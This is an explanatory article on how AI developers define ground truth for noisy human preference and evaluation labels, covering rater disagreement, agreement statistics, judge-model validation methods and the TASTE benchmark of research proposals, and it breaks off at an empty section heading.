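# Defining ground truth for noisy human preference and evaluation labels

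## What does a human label record, and what is it supposed to measure?

Human labels are people's judgements of an AI system's output. Developers of language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request (the prompt), use these labels to train and test their models. No instrument measures the quality of an answer, so developers pay people, known as raters, to compare or grade answers, and treat the resulting labels as evidence of quality. Engineers call the correct value of a label its ground truth. For some kinds of data, someone can look that value up later, but the quality of an answer can often be checked only against more human judgements, and raters make mistakes, disagree and sometimes overlook what matters.

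Suppose a person tells a chatbot about a headache that came on this morning with flickering vision, and asks what to do. Answer A names migraine as a likely cause, lists a few warning signs and advises seeing a doctor the same day. Answer B is half as long and somewhat kinder in tone, and recommends a dark room and a painkiller. Of three raters who see both answers, two pick A and one picks B. The dataset now holds three entries, A, A and B, probably without the raters' reasons. A developer who keeps only the majority vote stores a single A.

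The entries record only three choices, made on one occasion under one set of instructions. The developer wants them to measure something more, perhaps the medical soundness of the answers or the satisfaction of the person who asked. A worried user may well be happier with B even if it is less medically sound.

### Forms and uses of labels

A preference label records which of two outputs a rater preferred. On the platform that *MedArena* (2026) describes, for example, clinicians choose between two models' answers to a medical question. A pairwise choice spares the rater from deciding what deserves a 4 out of 5, but it doesn't record how much better the preferred output is, and it can force raters to choose when they have no preference. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of a public preference dataset from the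 AI company Anthropic and found pairs in which both answers gave harmful advice, e.g. on robbing a neighbour's house. The original raters had no "both are bad" option, so the labels on such pairs are close to random.

Rating scales record how strongly a rater agrees with a statement. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 lay people 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot and had them rate statements such as "I think the advice is accurate" on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One rater's 5 may mean the same as another's 6, which makes ratings harder to compare between people.

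A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, and for each criterion the rater records only whether the answer meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such labels by 186 physicians. The labels come from HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating language models' medical answers. Even when judging one answer on one criterion, the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, most of which had only two graders.

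Developers use labels for three main purposes. The best known is training. In the usual procedure, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises, developers collect preference comparisons from raters and fit a reward model to the pooled judgements, so that it can score outputs in the raters' place. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

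Developers also use human labels to check judge models, which are language models that grade in place of people, before relying on them. On HealthBench, as Borgohain and Mariathas recount, physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the theme, and agreement between physicians and the judge model fell in the same range. Whether that is a good result for the judge model depends on why the physicians disagreed.

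The last use of labels is to score a benchmark, a fixed test on which developers compare models, so errors in the labels become errors in the scores. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, an early example involving ChatGPT, reports that label noise in two benchmarks changed estimates of both human and machine performance, often by statistically significant margins.

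### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a number r and ties the numbers to the choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The scores r_A and r_B are latent (unobserved) variables that the developer infers from the choices. If two-thirds of all choices on the headache question went to A, then 2/3 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap r_A − r_B. This gives exp(−d) = 1/2, so d = ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula fixes only the gap, so A might score 0.69 and B zero, or A 5.69 and B 5. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives an equivalent form in which each answer has a positive "strength" exp(r), and the probability that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of the two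 strengths. With a gap of 0.69, A has twice the strength of B and so wins two-thirds of the time.

Three votes are far too few to estimate such a gap reliably. Developers instead fit the scores to large numbers of comparisons, choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. A ranking like MedArena's uses the same formula but scores whole language models instead of single answers.

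The formula treats the one vote for B as chance. A gap of 0.69 fits a pool of raters who each pick A two times out of three and, equally well, a pool in which two-thirds of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. A developer would presumably want to know which pool produced the data. Anything else that affects choices will also affect the scores unless the formula has a separate term for it. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) fitted a choice model of this family to a language model's decisions and added a term for presentation order, because earlier work had found that judge models' verdicts depend on which option comes first.

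### Four things that go by the name of noise

A rater may have picked B by mistake, because she misread the question or pressed the wrong button. Yeh and colleagues give an example from the Anthropic data. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The original rater chose an answer that was still about board games and rejected one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Most raters who made this choice would probably reverse it on a second look.

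A rater who judges with care may still judge differently on another day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this occasion noise in their book *Noise* (2021). *Precision in the Face of Noise* lists fatigue and time pressure among its causes. Occasion noise can be large among experts. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, review a study in which surgeons judged the same 19 test cases twice, and in 12 of the cases at least a fifth of the responses changed. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 percent of the time. The evidence is less direct for the preference data that developers use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms,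 and describes inconsistency as routine for the typical rater. But it bases this conclusion on how raters treated similar prompts, so some of the inconsistency may be a sensible response to differences in content. A rater's standard can also drift over months, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

Another possibility is that the rater prefers short, kind answers and would pick B every time. Stable differences between raters take two forms. Some raters are stricter than others overall, and some have firm views on particular kinds of case. Dlugos and colleagues illustrate the second form with a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram because he once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer. On HealthBench, differences in strictness were small. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent of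 the variance in the labels, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Views on particular cases may matter far more, but it is impossible to tell from this dataset because no physician graded the same case twice. The 81.8 percent of variance that neither the physician nor the criterion explains includes both these views and occasion noise. It arguably also includes real differences in answer quality, because the statistical model had no term for the individual answer.

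Finally, all three raters may make the same mistake. The headache may call for an emergency visit that neither answer mentions, and the raters may all have missed the omission. Or the raters may share a bias, such as the preference for fluent wrong answers that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists among the common errors in preference data. The votes may then be unanimous, or split two to one over something irrelevant.

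Relabelling the item would tell most of these explanations apart, at least in principle:

| Explanation | The same rater labels the item again | Another rater labels the item | Effect of averaging over many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects the label | Usually does not repeat the slip | Mostly removes it |
| Inconsistency over time | May give a different label | May give either label | Mostly removes it |
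| Stable difference between raters | Gives the same label | May give a different label | Blends it into the average view of the pool |
| Error that all raters share | Gives the same label | Gives the same label | Leaves it in place |

Label noise, in the strict sense, is variation in an item's labels that arises from labelling it again. Slips and a rater's inconsistency over time both count. Stable differences between raters count only when a different rater gives the new label, and they need not involve a mistake by anyone. An error that all raters share is systematic error. It shifts every label in the same direction, so adding raters only makes the wrong answer look better established.

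### Agreement and accuracy

Because the correct value is usually out of reach, developers often report how far raters agree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers as acceptable or not:

| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1: not acceptable | 10 | 10 | 20 |
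| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, or 80 percent. But each of them accepts 80 percent of all answers, so they would often coincide even if neither read a word. By chance alone both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the answers and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, which makes 68 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

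kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It depends on how common each label is. If both raters had accepted half of the answers, the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Low values are common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa for major depression was 0.28.

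Percent agreement and kappa don't depend on whether the raters' verdicts are correct. Both would stay the same even if all 70 answers that both raters accepted recommended a dangerous dose.

Something similar happened in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), where lay people judged medical answers without knowing the source. Four physicians had first rated answers from GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old, and the researchers classed an answer as low in accuracy if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or "no". The lay raters still called these answers valid in 87 percent of their judgements, compared with 81 percent for answers written by doctors. But the physicians' ratings are open to question, because physicians rated the AI answers below the doctors' answers when they knew the source, while six others who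 did not know it rated the two about equally. Lay raters did better in Denecke and Gabarron's more recent survey, where more people rejected the advice than accepted it for each of the five inaccurate answers. The closest result was for a headache with visual disturbance: 36 percent called the inaccurate advice accurate, 42 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. In that survey, the researchers decided what was accurate without a clinician.

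Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reviews a survey in which 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees worked through five surgical cases. The last case included a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 respondents reported it. Two respondents chosen at random would therefore agree about 91 percent of the time, nearly always because neither had reported the gorilla. Some may have seen it and not thought it worth mentioning. In another study from the same review, however, 33 of 50 radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass, so a majority vote would have labeled the scan as having no mass.

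Raters can also disagree widely when nobody has made a mistake. Yeh and colleagues sorted the low-agreement items in the Anthropic data by apparent cause. Mislabelling accounted for 2 percent, subjective questions for 28 percent, different criteria for 29 percent, and different thresholds for the same criterion for 37 percent. In one item, a user had asked for more places to visit in San Diego. One answer suggested Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer, and without knowing the user, no rater could have been wrong to prefer either. Researchers use the term "human label variation" for disagreement in which more than one answer is defensible. The percentages depend on Yeh and colleagues' own reading of a single dataset, and someone else might call carelessness what they filed under "different thresholds", but mistakes would have to be many times more common to account for most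 of the disagreement.

Much of the mathematics for combining labels nonetheless assumes a single correct answer. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe the standard version, in which every item has one true label that nobody observes, and any label that differs from it is noise. They also acknowledge that a well-defined, objective truth does not always exist, and that it may not in medical diagnosis, for example. The assumption plainly fails for the San Diego question. In the headache example, it might hold for the advice to see a doctor but not for the tone, and a vote for A or B does not separate the two.

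## Which quantities can count as the truth?

A developer can separate safety from tone by asking raters about each one separately. Suppose ten raters see only answer B, the short one that recommends a dark room and a painkiller, and say whether the person could safely follow it. Six say "safe" and four, including the only two neurologists in the group, say "not safe". On a second reading, one of the six notices the flickering vision and changes her label to "not safe". A scan the next day finds nothing that needed urgent treatment.

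The correct label depends on what the developer wants to know. The reference target is the quantity that the developer chooses to treat as the truth for a given purpose. The reference label is the value that stands in for that quantity on a single item. There are five main candidates for the target, and they lead to different labels on this item.

### Five candidates

Some questions have an answer that someone can check later without asking for opinions, such as whether a program passes its tests. For answer B, the checkable fact might be whether the person had a condition that needed treatment that day. The definition has to specify the outcome and when to check it. The outcome is still an imperfect measure of the quality of the advice, because a reckless answer can turn out well.

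An expert verdict is the label a qualified person gives after seeing specified evidence. Developers may have experts label every item or call in an adjudicator only when the raters disagree. The physicians on HealthBench disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, so a complete definition also includes who counts as an expert and what happens when experts disagree.

The majority view is a property of a population. The reference label is "safe" if more than half of the population would call the answer safe. For ratings on a scale, the population mean replaces the majority. A panel of raters only estimates these quantities. If 60 percent of the population would say "safe", a random panel of ten would have a majority for "not safe" about 17 percent of the time and a tie about 20 percent of the time.

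The developer also has to name the population, since the majority of users may well disagree with the majority of neurologists. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to claims of "human-level" performance because the humans are often whoever was easy to recruit. They propose the world's population as the reference. Since nobody has tested everyone, they give a language model the success rate and demographics of a known group and have it estimate the rate for the world. They report low errors for their best versions, but they could check the estimates only against people who had taken the tests.

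A developer can also keep the whole distribution of answers, here 60 percent "safe" and 40 percent "not safe". Unlike a majority vote, this distinguishes a six-to-four split from a unanimous panel.

The last candidate is each rater's own considered judgement, meaning the label she would stand by after careful review. Each item then has one reference label per rater, and a label is wrong only if the rater who gave it would take it back after such a review. This definition assumes that each rater would reach a settled view, which is not always the case.

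Now suppose two judge models, X and Y, assess answer B. X assigns a 95 percent probability that the answer is safe and Y assigns 45 percent, so X's verdict is "safe" and Y's is "not safe".

| Reference target | Reference label for answer B | Better judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checked later | Safe | X |
| Verdict of the neurologists | Not safe | Y |
| Majority of the panel's first labels | Safe | X |
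| Distribution of the panel's first labels | 60% safe, 40% not safe | Y (off by 15 points; X is off by 35) |
| Each rater's considered judgement | Five "safe", five "not safe" | Tie (each verdict matches five raters) |

The majority and the later fact agree here only because the scan was clear. If it had shown a bleed, the later fact would have favoured Y, and the other four rows would not have changed. The majority depends on one careless reading, because the reviewed labels are tied.

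Such reversals may cancel out over a whole benchmark, but this is not guaranteed. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that two ways of scoring judge models can rank some pair of them in opposite orders unless one score always rises with the other. A score against the majority does not always rise with a score against the distribution.

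### One truth or several?

The standard model that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, with one true label per item, rests on a reasonable argument. Its first premise is that the question has a single correct answer, no matter who answers. Whether someone had a bleed in the brain clearly has a single correct answer, but whether a response is helpful may not. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* traces the difficulty to ambiguous and vague instructions. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

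Luke Guerdan writes in the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that more context and tighter definitions help, but often cannot remove the problem entirely for properties like helpfulness or relevance. He is answering an objection that a defender of the single truth could raise, that developers should write better questions.

The argument also holds only if raters err independently and are right more often than not. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of nine 90 percent. But when the question is too hard for the raters, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time. The two neurologists may have seen something that the six missed, and nobody can tell from the vote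 count whether they did.

Developers need one label for each answer because they must either show it or block it, and a decision rule is enough to supply that label. A developer could block any answer that at least 30 percent of raters consider unsafe, which would block answer B, or set the cutoff at 50 percent, which would allow it. Guerdan and colleagues describe this cutoff as a matter of policy, and the ratings do not determine it.

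Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the idea of a single truth in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which lists "one truth" first among seven myths about human annotation. Barbara Plank argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that annotator disagreement matters at every stage, from collecting data to training and evaluating models.

The case for human label variation starts from the observation that careful raters disagree and would disagree again if asked to repeat the task. Yeh and colleagues support this with their finding that only 2 percent of low-agreement items were mislabelled. But a consistent opinion can still be a bad one, like that of a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram.

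So the argument also assumes that several of the competing answers are defensible. This is obvious for the San Diego recommendations. It is less obvious for answer B, but may be partly true. Two neurologists could agree that the chance of a dangerous condition is 1 percent and still disagree on whether that is low enough to stay at home, because the word "safe" covers both an estimate of risk and a view about how much risk is acceptable. A defender of the single truth would probably ask about the two separately, and would be right to, but later cases could confirm only the estimate.

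The remaining premise is that a single label leaves out information that changes the results, and judge models X and Y show that this can happen. That does not necessarily make the distribution the truth, because the 40 percent and the 60 percent include mistakes as well as opinions, such as the one vote for "safe", out of six, that was a misreading.

Neither argument holds for every task. Assuming a single truth works better for arithmetic, code with adequate tests, whether a quotation appears in a document, and diagnoses that a later test can confirm, while assuming human label variation works better for helpfulness, tone, offensiveness and recommendations to an unknown user. Medical advice usually mixes the two, which is a reason to split it into separate questions. In content moderation, there may be one correct label only because the developer has set a policy on whose verdict is final.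 Such conventions are common in measurement. Romero and colleagues point out that many scales depend on agreed reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water for temperature. A statistical test can help show which kind of truth a dataset supports, but the developer still has to decide what the label is for.

### Checking a judge model when several answers are reasonable

Developers usually validate a judge model by collecting several human labels per item, taking the majority vote as the gold label, and counting how often the judge model matches it. Guerdan and colleagues examine what goes wrong when an item has more than one reasonable answer. They find that much of the problem starts with how developers ask the question.

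In a forced choice, the rater has to pick one option. She could instead be allowed to select every option she considers reasonable, and Guerdan and colleagues call the options she selects her response set. Suppose that four of the ten raters would then tick only "safe", two would tick only "not safe", and four would tick both because the user's message leaves too much open. If those last four split evenly when forced to choose, the panel divides six to four. A panel in which six raters would tick only "safe" and four only "not safe" produces the same forced-choice split.

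| How the developer combines the ratings | Panel in which four raters tick both | Panel in which nobody ticks both |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of forced choices ("hard" aggregation) | Safe | Safe |
| Shares of forced choices ("soft" aggregation) | 60% safe, 40% not safe | 60% safe, 40% not safe |
| Share of raters who tick each option ("soft response set") | 80% safe, 60% not safe | 60% safe, 40% not safe |
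| Options that at least half of the raters tick ("hard response set") | Safe and not safe | Safe |

The forced choices are identical for the two panels, so keeping the full distribution of them does not help. Guerdan and colleagues express the relationship as

O = F E θ

θ is the share of raters with each stable response set, the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. E gives the probabilities that a slip changes one response set into another. F gives the probabilities of picking each option from a given response set, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. In the first panel there are no slips, and θ = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for raters who endorse only "safe", only "not safe", and both, so the share that chooses "safe" is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, a developer can recover θ from O only if the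 list of options has an entry for every possible response set. In this example, adding "both are reasonable" would be enough.

This matters for judge models because they may resolve doubtful cases differently from people. For example, a judge model's response sets might match the first panel's exactly, but the model might always pick "not safe" when it would tick both. It would then choose "not safe" 60 percent of the time, so its usual verdict would contradict the gold label. A judge model that always picks "safe" would match the gold label perfectly.

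Guerdan and colleagues first tested the consequences on a public dataset of online comments that raters had marked for toxicity. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who chose it would also have ticked "toxic". They then measured how often each of five judge models would agree with the raters on whether to allow or suppress a comment, using a cutoff of 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when the judges were validated against the majority vote, whatever the assumed share. It was the right choice at a share of zero. At 0.3, however, its decisions matched the raters' on 55 percent of comments, while Mistral Small's matched on 84 percent. The widely quoted figure of 34 percent is this shortfall relative to Mistral Small's rate, (0.84 − 0.55) / 0.84.

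That figure is out of date. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the usual validation picks a judge model that performs as much as 31 percent worse than the one that validation with response sets would pick. In one comparison in the repository, the best judge model ranked fourth under forced choice.

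The 31 percent is a worst case, while the 34 percent depended heavily on the assumed share. With an assumed share of 0.4, the same comparison gives 42 percent against 100, a shortfall of 58 percent. Guerdan and colleagues had no human response sets to check the assumption against, so they relied on the judge models' own behaviour, which implied shares between 0.04 and 0.44. The two models closest to the human ratings had implied shares above 0.3. The percentages also measure performance against decisions based on the share of raters who would tick an option. A developer who wants to match specialists or later facts would need a different comparison.

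The remedy requires fairly little labeling. According to Guerdan's notes in the repository, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to reconstruct the response sets of a larger forced-choice dataset reasonably well. In the preprint's simulations, one rating per item with a complete list of options was as useful for choosing a judge model as three ratings per item with an incomplete list. Random rating errors often left the ranking of judge models intact, because all the models are compared against the same human labels, but the errors did distort estimates of how common toxic output was.

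### Comparing a model with each rater in turn

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that doesn't use a gold label. A developer leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or the excluded rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

Suppose the developer leaves out one of the six raters who first said "safe" on the headache item. Five of the other nine said "safe", so the excluded rater and judge model X each agree with 5/9 of them, and Y agrees with 4/9. If the developer instead leaves out one of the neurologists, six of the other nine said "safe", so the neurologist and Y each agree with 3/9, and X agrees with 6/9.

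The developer repeats this over all items and calculates two shares for each rater:

ρ_model = share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the rater

ρ_rater = share of items on which the rater scores at least as high as the model

Ties count towards both ρ_model and ρ_rater. The model wins against a rater if a t-test supports ρ_model > ρ_rater − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore win against an expert while doing somewhat worse than the expert. After a correction for running several tests at once, the model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

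The test was tried on ten datasets with six models, all from generations since replaced. In nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but the results varied widely. On images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six raters and GPT-4o against none. On a set of paired chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68 percent of items, slightly above the 66 percent agreement between the experts, but without examples in its prompt it won against none of the three experts. A developer who looked only at percent agreement might have concluded that the model was good enough.

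The test still has a target, although the developer never writes it down. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge model scores best by always giving the majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the mean. This is why judge model X never scores below any rater on the headache item and outscores both neurologists. Y, which gives the neurologists' answer, scores below six of the ten raters. In practice, the test's average score also ranks models much as plain accuracy against the majority vote does. On the datasets with categorical labels, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

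The choice of raters matters for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with weak raters, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree. High disagreement makes the test harder to pass. They consider this a useful warning when the instructions are unclear or the raters unqualified, but they call for other methods on subjective tasks, where a model may fail even though its answers are defensible. If all the raters overlook the same danger, a model that correctly flags it will score lower than each of them.

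Calderon and colleagues also offer variants, including one for developers who trust a single expert. It scores both the model and the non-experts by their agreement with that expert. If either neurologist were the trusted expert, judge model Y would score higher than X on the headache item.

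## How do AI developers choose a reference in practice?

Developers rarely name one of these candidates as their target. Readers usually have to infer the target from whom the developers asked, what instructions they gave, and what they did when people disagreed.

In OpenAI's early work on human feedback, the company's own researchers were the reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI hired labellers to compare summaries and checked their choices against the researchers'. On one subset, labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent. In the training data, using the majority choice of three labellers instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The researchers agreed with one another much more often, about 95 percent of the time, on comparisons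 they had discussed together.

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time (± 1.5). A second group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time (± 1.3). Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening can't explain the higher figure. OpenAI also asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation, and both labels would be correct under the instructions given at the time.

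Later projects often collect several labels per item. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, four people labelled each of 1,752 items. On average, a person agreed with the others 67 percent of the time. Developers have also replaced general labellers with specialists, split quality into separate criteria and, in one recent case, had the raters talk to each other.

### Judging research proposals

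Nobody can look up which of two research proposals is better, and carrying out both would take months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) present an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether language models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

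Four researchers, working alone, gave each prompt's proposals overall scores from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each prompt. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores. The first round took 90 minutes for five prompts, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

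To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in her discussion:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The widely quoted rise from 53 to 68 percent depends on both discussion and the confidence filter. Discussion without the filter left agreement at chance level, and the filter without discussion gave 59 percent. The strong-confidence figures rest on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after it. Even if all the comparisons were independent, the nine-point difference between 59 and 68 percent would have a standard error of about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance.

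For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was still highly confident in both judgements after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Her preference became the gold label. For proposals on the same prompt, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68 to 83 percent but left fewer than 20 comparisons. Pairing proposals from different prompts gave them many more comparisons, and requiring the gap raised agreement on these from 64 to 79 percent. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 percent. The estimate ranged from 70 to 82 percent when they randomly chose most of the pairs to drop.

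Baig and colleagues calculated the 77 percent in an unusual way, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. They drew one score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair. They counted an agreement if the proposal with the gold label got the higher score, and they ignored ties.

Suppose the gold label favours proposal P over proposal Q. A lenient researcher gives P a 4 and Q a 3, and a strict researcher gives P a 2 and Q a 1. Both prefer P, so comparing each researcher's own two scores shows 100 percent agreement with the gold label. If each proposal's score is instead drawn at random from either researcher, four results are equally likely: 4 against 3, 4 against 1, 2 against 3 and 2 against 1. P loses when the strict researcher scores P and the lenient one scores Q, so agreement drops to 75 percent.

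The more common measure uses only pairs for which another researcher scored both proposals, so differences in strictness cancel out. It gives 83 percent agreement on the benchmark but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, and those 50 may be easier than the rest. Baig and colleagues believe their own estimate is slightly too low for the reason the example shows.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the gold label on 60 percent of pairs, and the other 18 models scored between 41 and 59 percent. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so nearly all are consistent with guessing. Part of the shortfall involves a rubric rule that told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models received the same rule but often didn't follow it. With the prompts visible, Fable 5 scored 69 percent on pairs from different prompts and 31 percent on the 18 pairs that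 shared a prompt.

The instructions also told the models to predict how one researcher had scored the proposals. Baig and colleagues tried a second version that asked for the models' own judgement, and compared the two versions on 52 pairs that excluded the most frequent proposals. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 62 to 56 percent when predicting the researcher's scores, while Opus 5 led by 62 to 57 percent when the models gave their own judgement. Differences this small on 52 pairs could be chance, but a model could also be better at predicting someone's opinion than at judging a proposal, or the reverse.

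### What filtering for agreement changes

Baig and colleagues filtered the pairs for cases where people agree because they had no better standard. They argue that developers have to treat human judgement as ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, but that frequent disagreement makes it unclear what the truth should be. Filtering is a sensible way to build a test, because if a second researcher reproduces a label only 53 percent of the time, even a model with excellent judgement might score little better than one that guesses.

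But agreement can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose researchers compare 100 pairs of proposals. In 30 pairs, one proposal is clearly better, and each researcher has a 90 percent chance of choosing it. The other 70 pairs are so close that researchers choose at random. Two researchers agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the clear pairs and 50 percent of the close ones, or about 60 percent overall. A developer who drops the close pairs can report 82 percent agreement instead of about 60.

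The remaining labels are more repeatable, but they cover easier comparisons. In the full TASTE dataset, more than 70 percent of the scores were a 2 or a 3, and researchers were told in the rubric to expect many ideas of similar quality. A mentor with room for one more project often has to choose between two good proposals, and requiring a two-point gap removes most such choices from the benchmark. A high score on TASTE would show that a model can distinguish proposals a researcher rates highly from ones she rates poorly, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could help the mentor. The filter does make the current result more striking, since most models fail even on the clearer pairs.

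Developers also risk treating agreement as the definition of quality. Baig and colleagues collected labels for 24 more prompts, with only four of the ten researchers and a somewhat different way of generating proposals. They judged these labels to be lower in quality because agreement was much lower. They may be right, but agreement would also be lower if the proposals were closer in quality or the topics more controversial.

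### Does discussion correct mistakes or produce conformity?

Discussion can correct some mistakes. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A partner can fix both by pointing them out. But 23 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 percent came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. If researchers come to agree on these, it is harder to say that anyone has corrected an error.

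In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred proposal A, with strong confidence, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought A lacked novelty and cited research in favour of proposal C. They agreed to disagree, but afterwards she gave A and C the same score, while still ranking A first. She may have learned something from the research he cited, or she may have been polite, and it is difficult to tell which. Either way, the benchmark uses the scores, so her preference for A over C would no longer count.

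Baig and colleagues guarded against the simplest kind of conformity by measuring each pair's agreement with the other pair. Partners who merely gave in to each other would agree more with each other, but not necessarily with the other pair. The researchers also tested whether compromise alone would have the same effect, by averaging the partners' scores from before the discussion. This gave 57 percent agreement, compared with 59 percent for the strong-confidence scores before discussion and 68 percent after it. The samples are small, but they give no sign that averaging alone would produce the increase.

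Two pairs could still drift in the same direction if everyone defers to the same well-known views, and all ten researchers came through two AI safety organisations. The confidence ratings may matter even more. Agreement across all confidence levels did not rise after discussion, so the discussions may have shown researchers which preferences a colleague shared more than they improved those preferences. A researcher whose partner agrees with her has good reason to report strong confidence, so the confidence filter would select partly for agreement, even though it doesn't use the other pair's scores.

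Results from outside the group would help settle the matter, and other benchmarks of research taste use such results as their reference. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which papers attract citations, although its authors suspect that this is a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has models write proposals from a snapshot of the literature that ends in 2025, then scores them by how closely they match what the same fields published in 2026. Both references can be checked, but they measure what a field pursued or cited, and a field can neglect good ideas. *IdeaTaste* offers some evidence that such neglect does not explain its own results. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared.

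### Experts as graders

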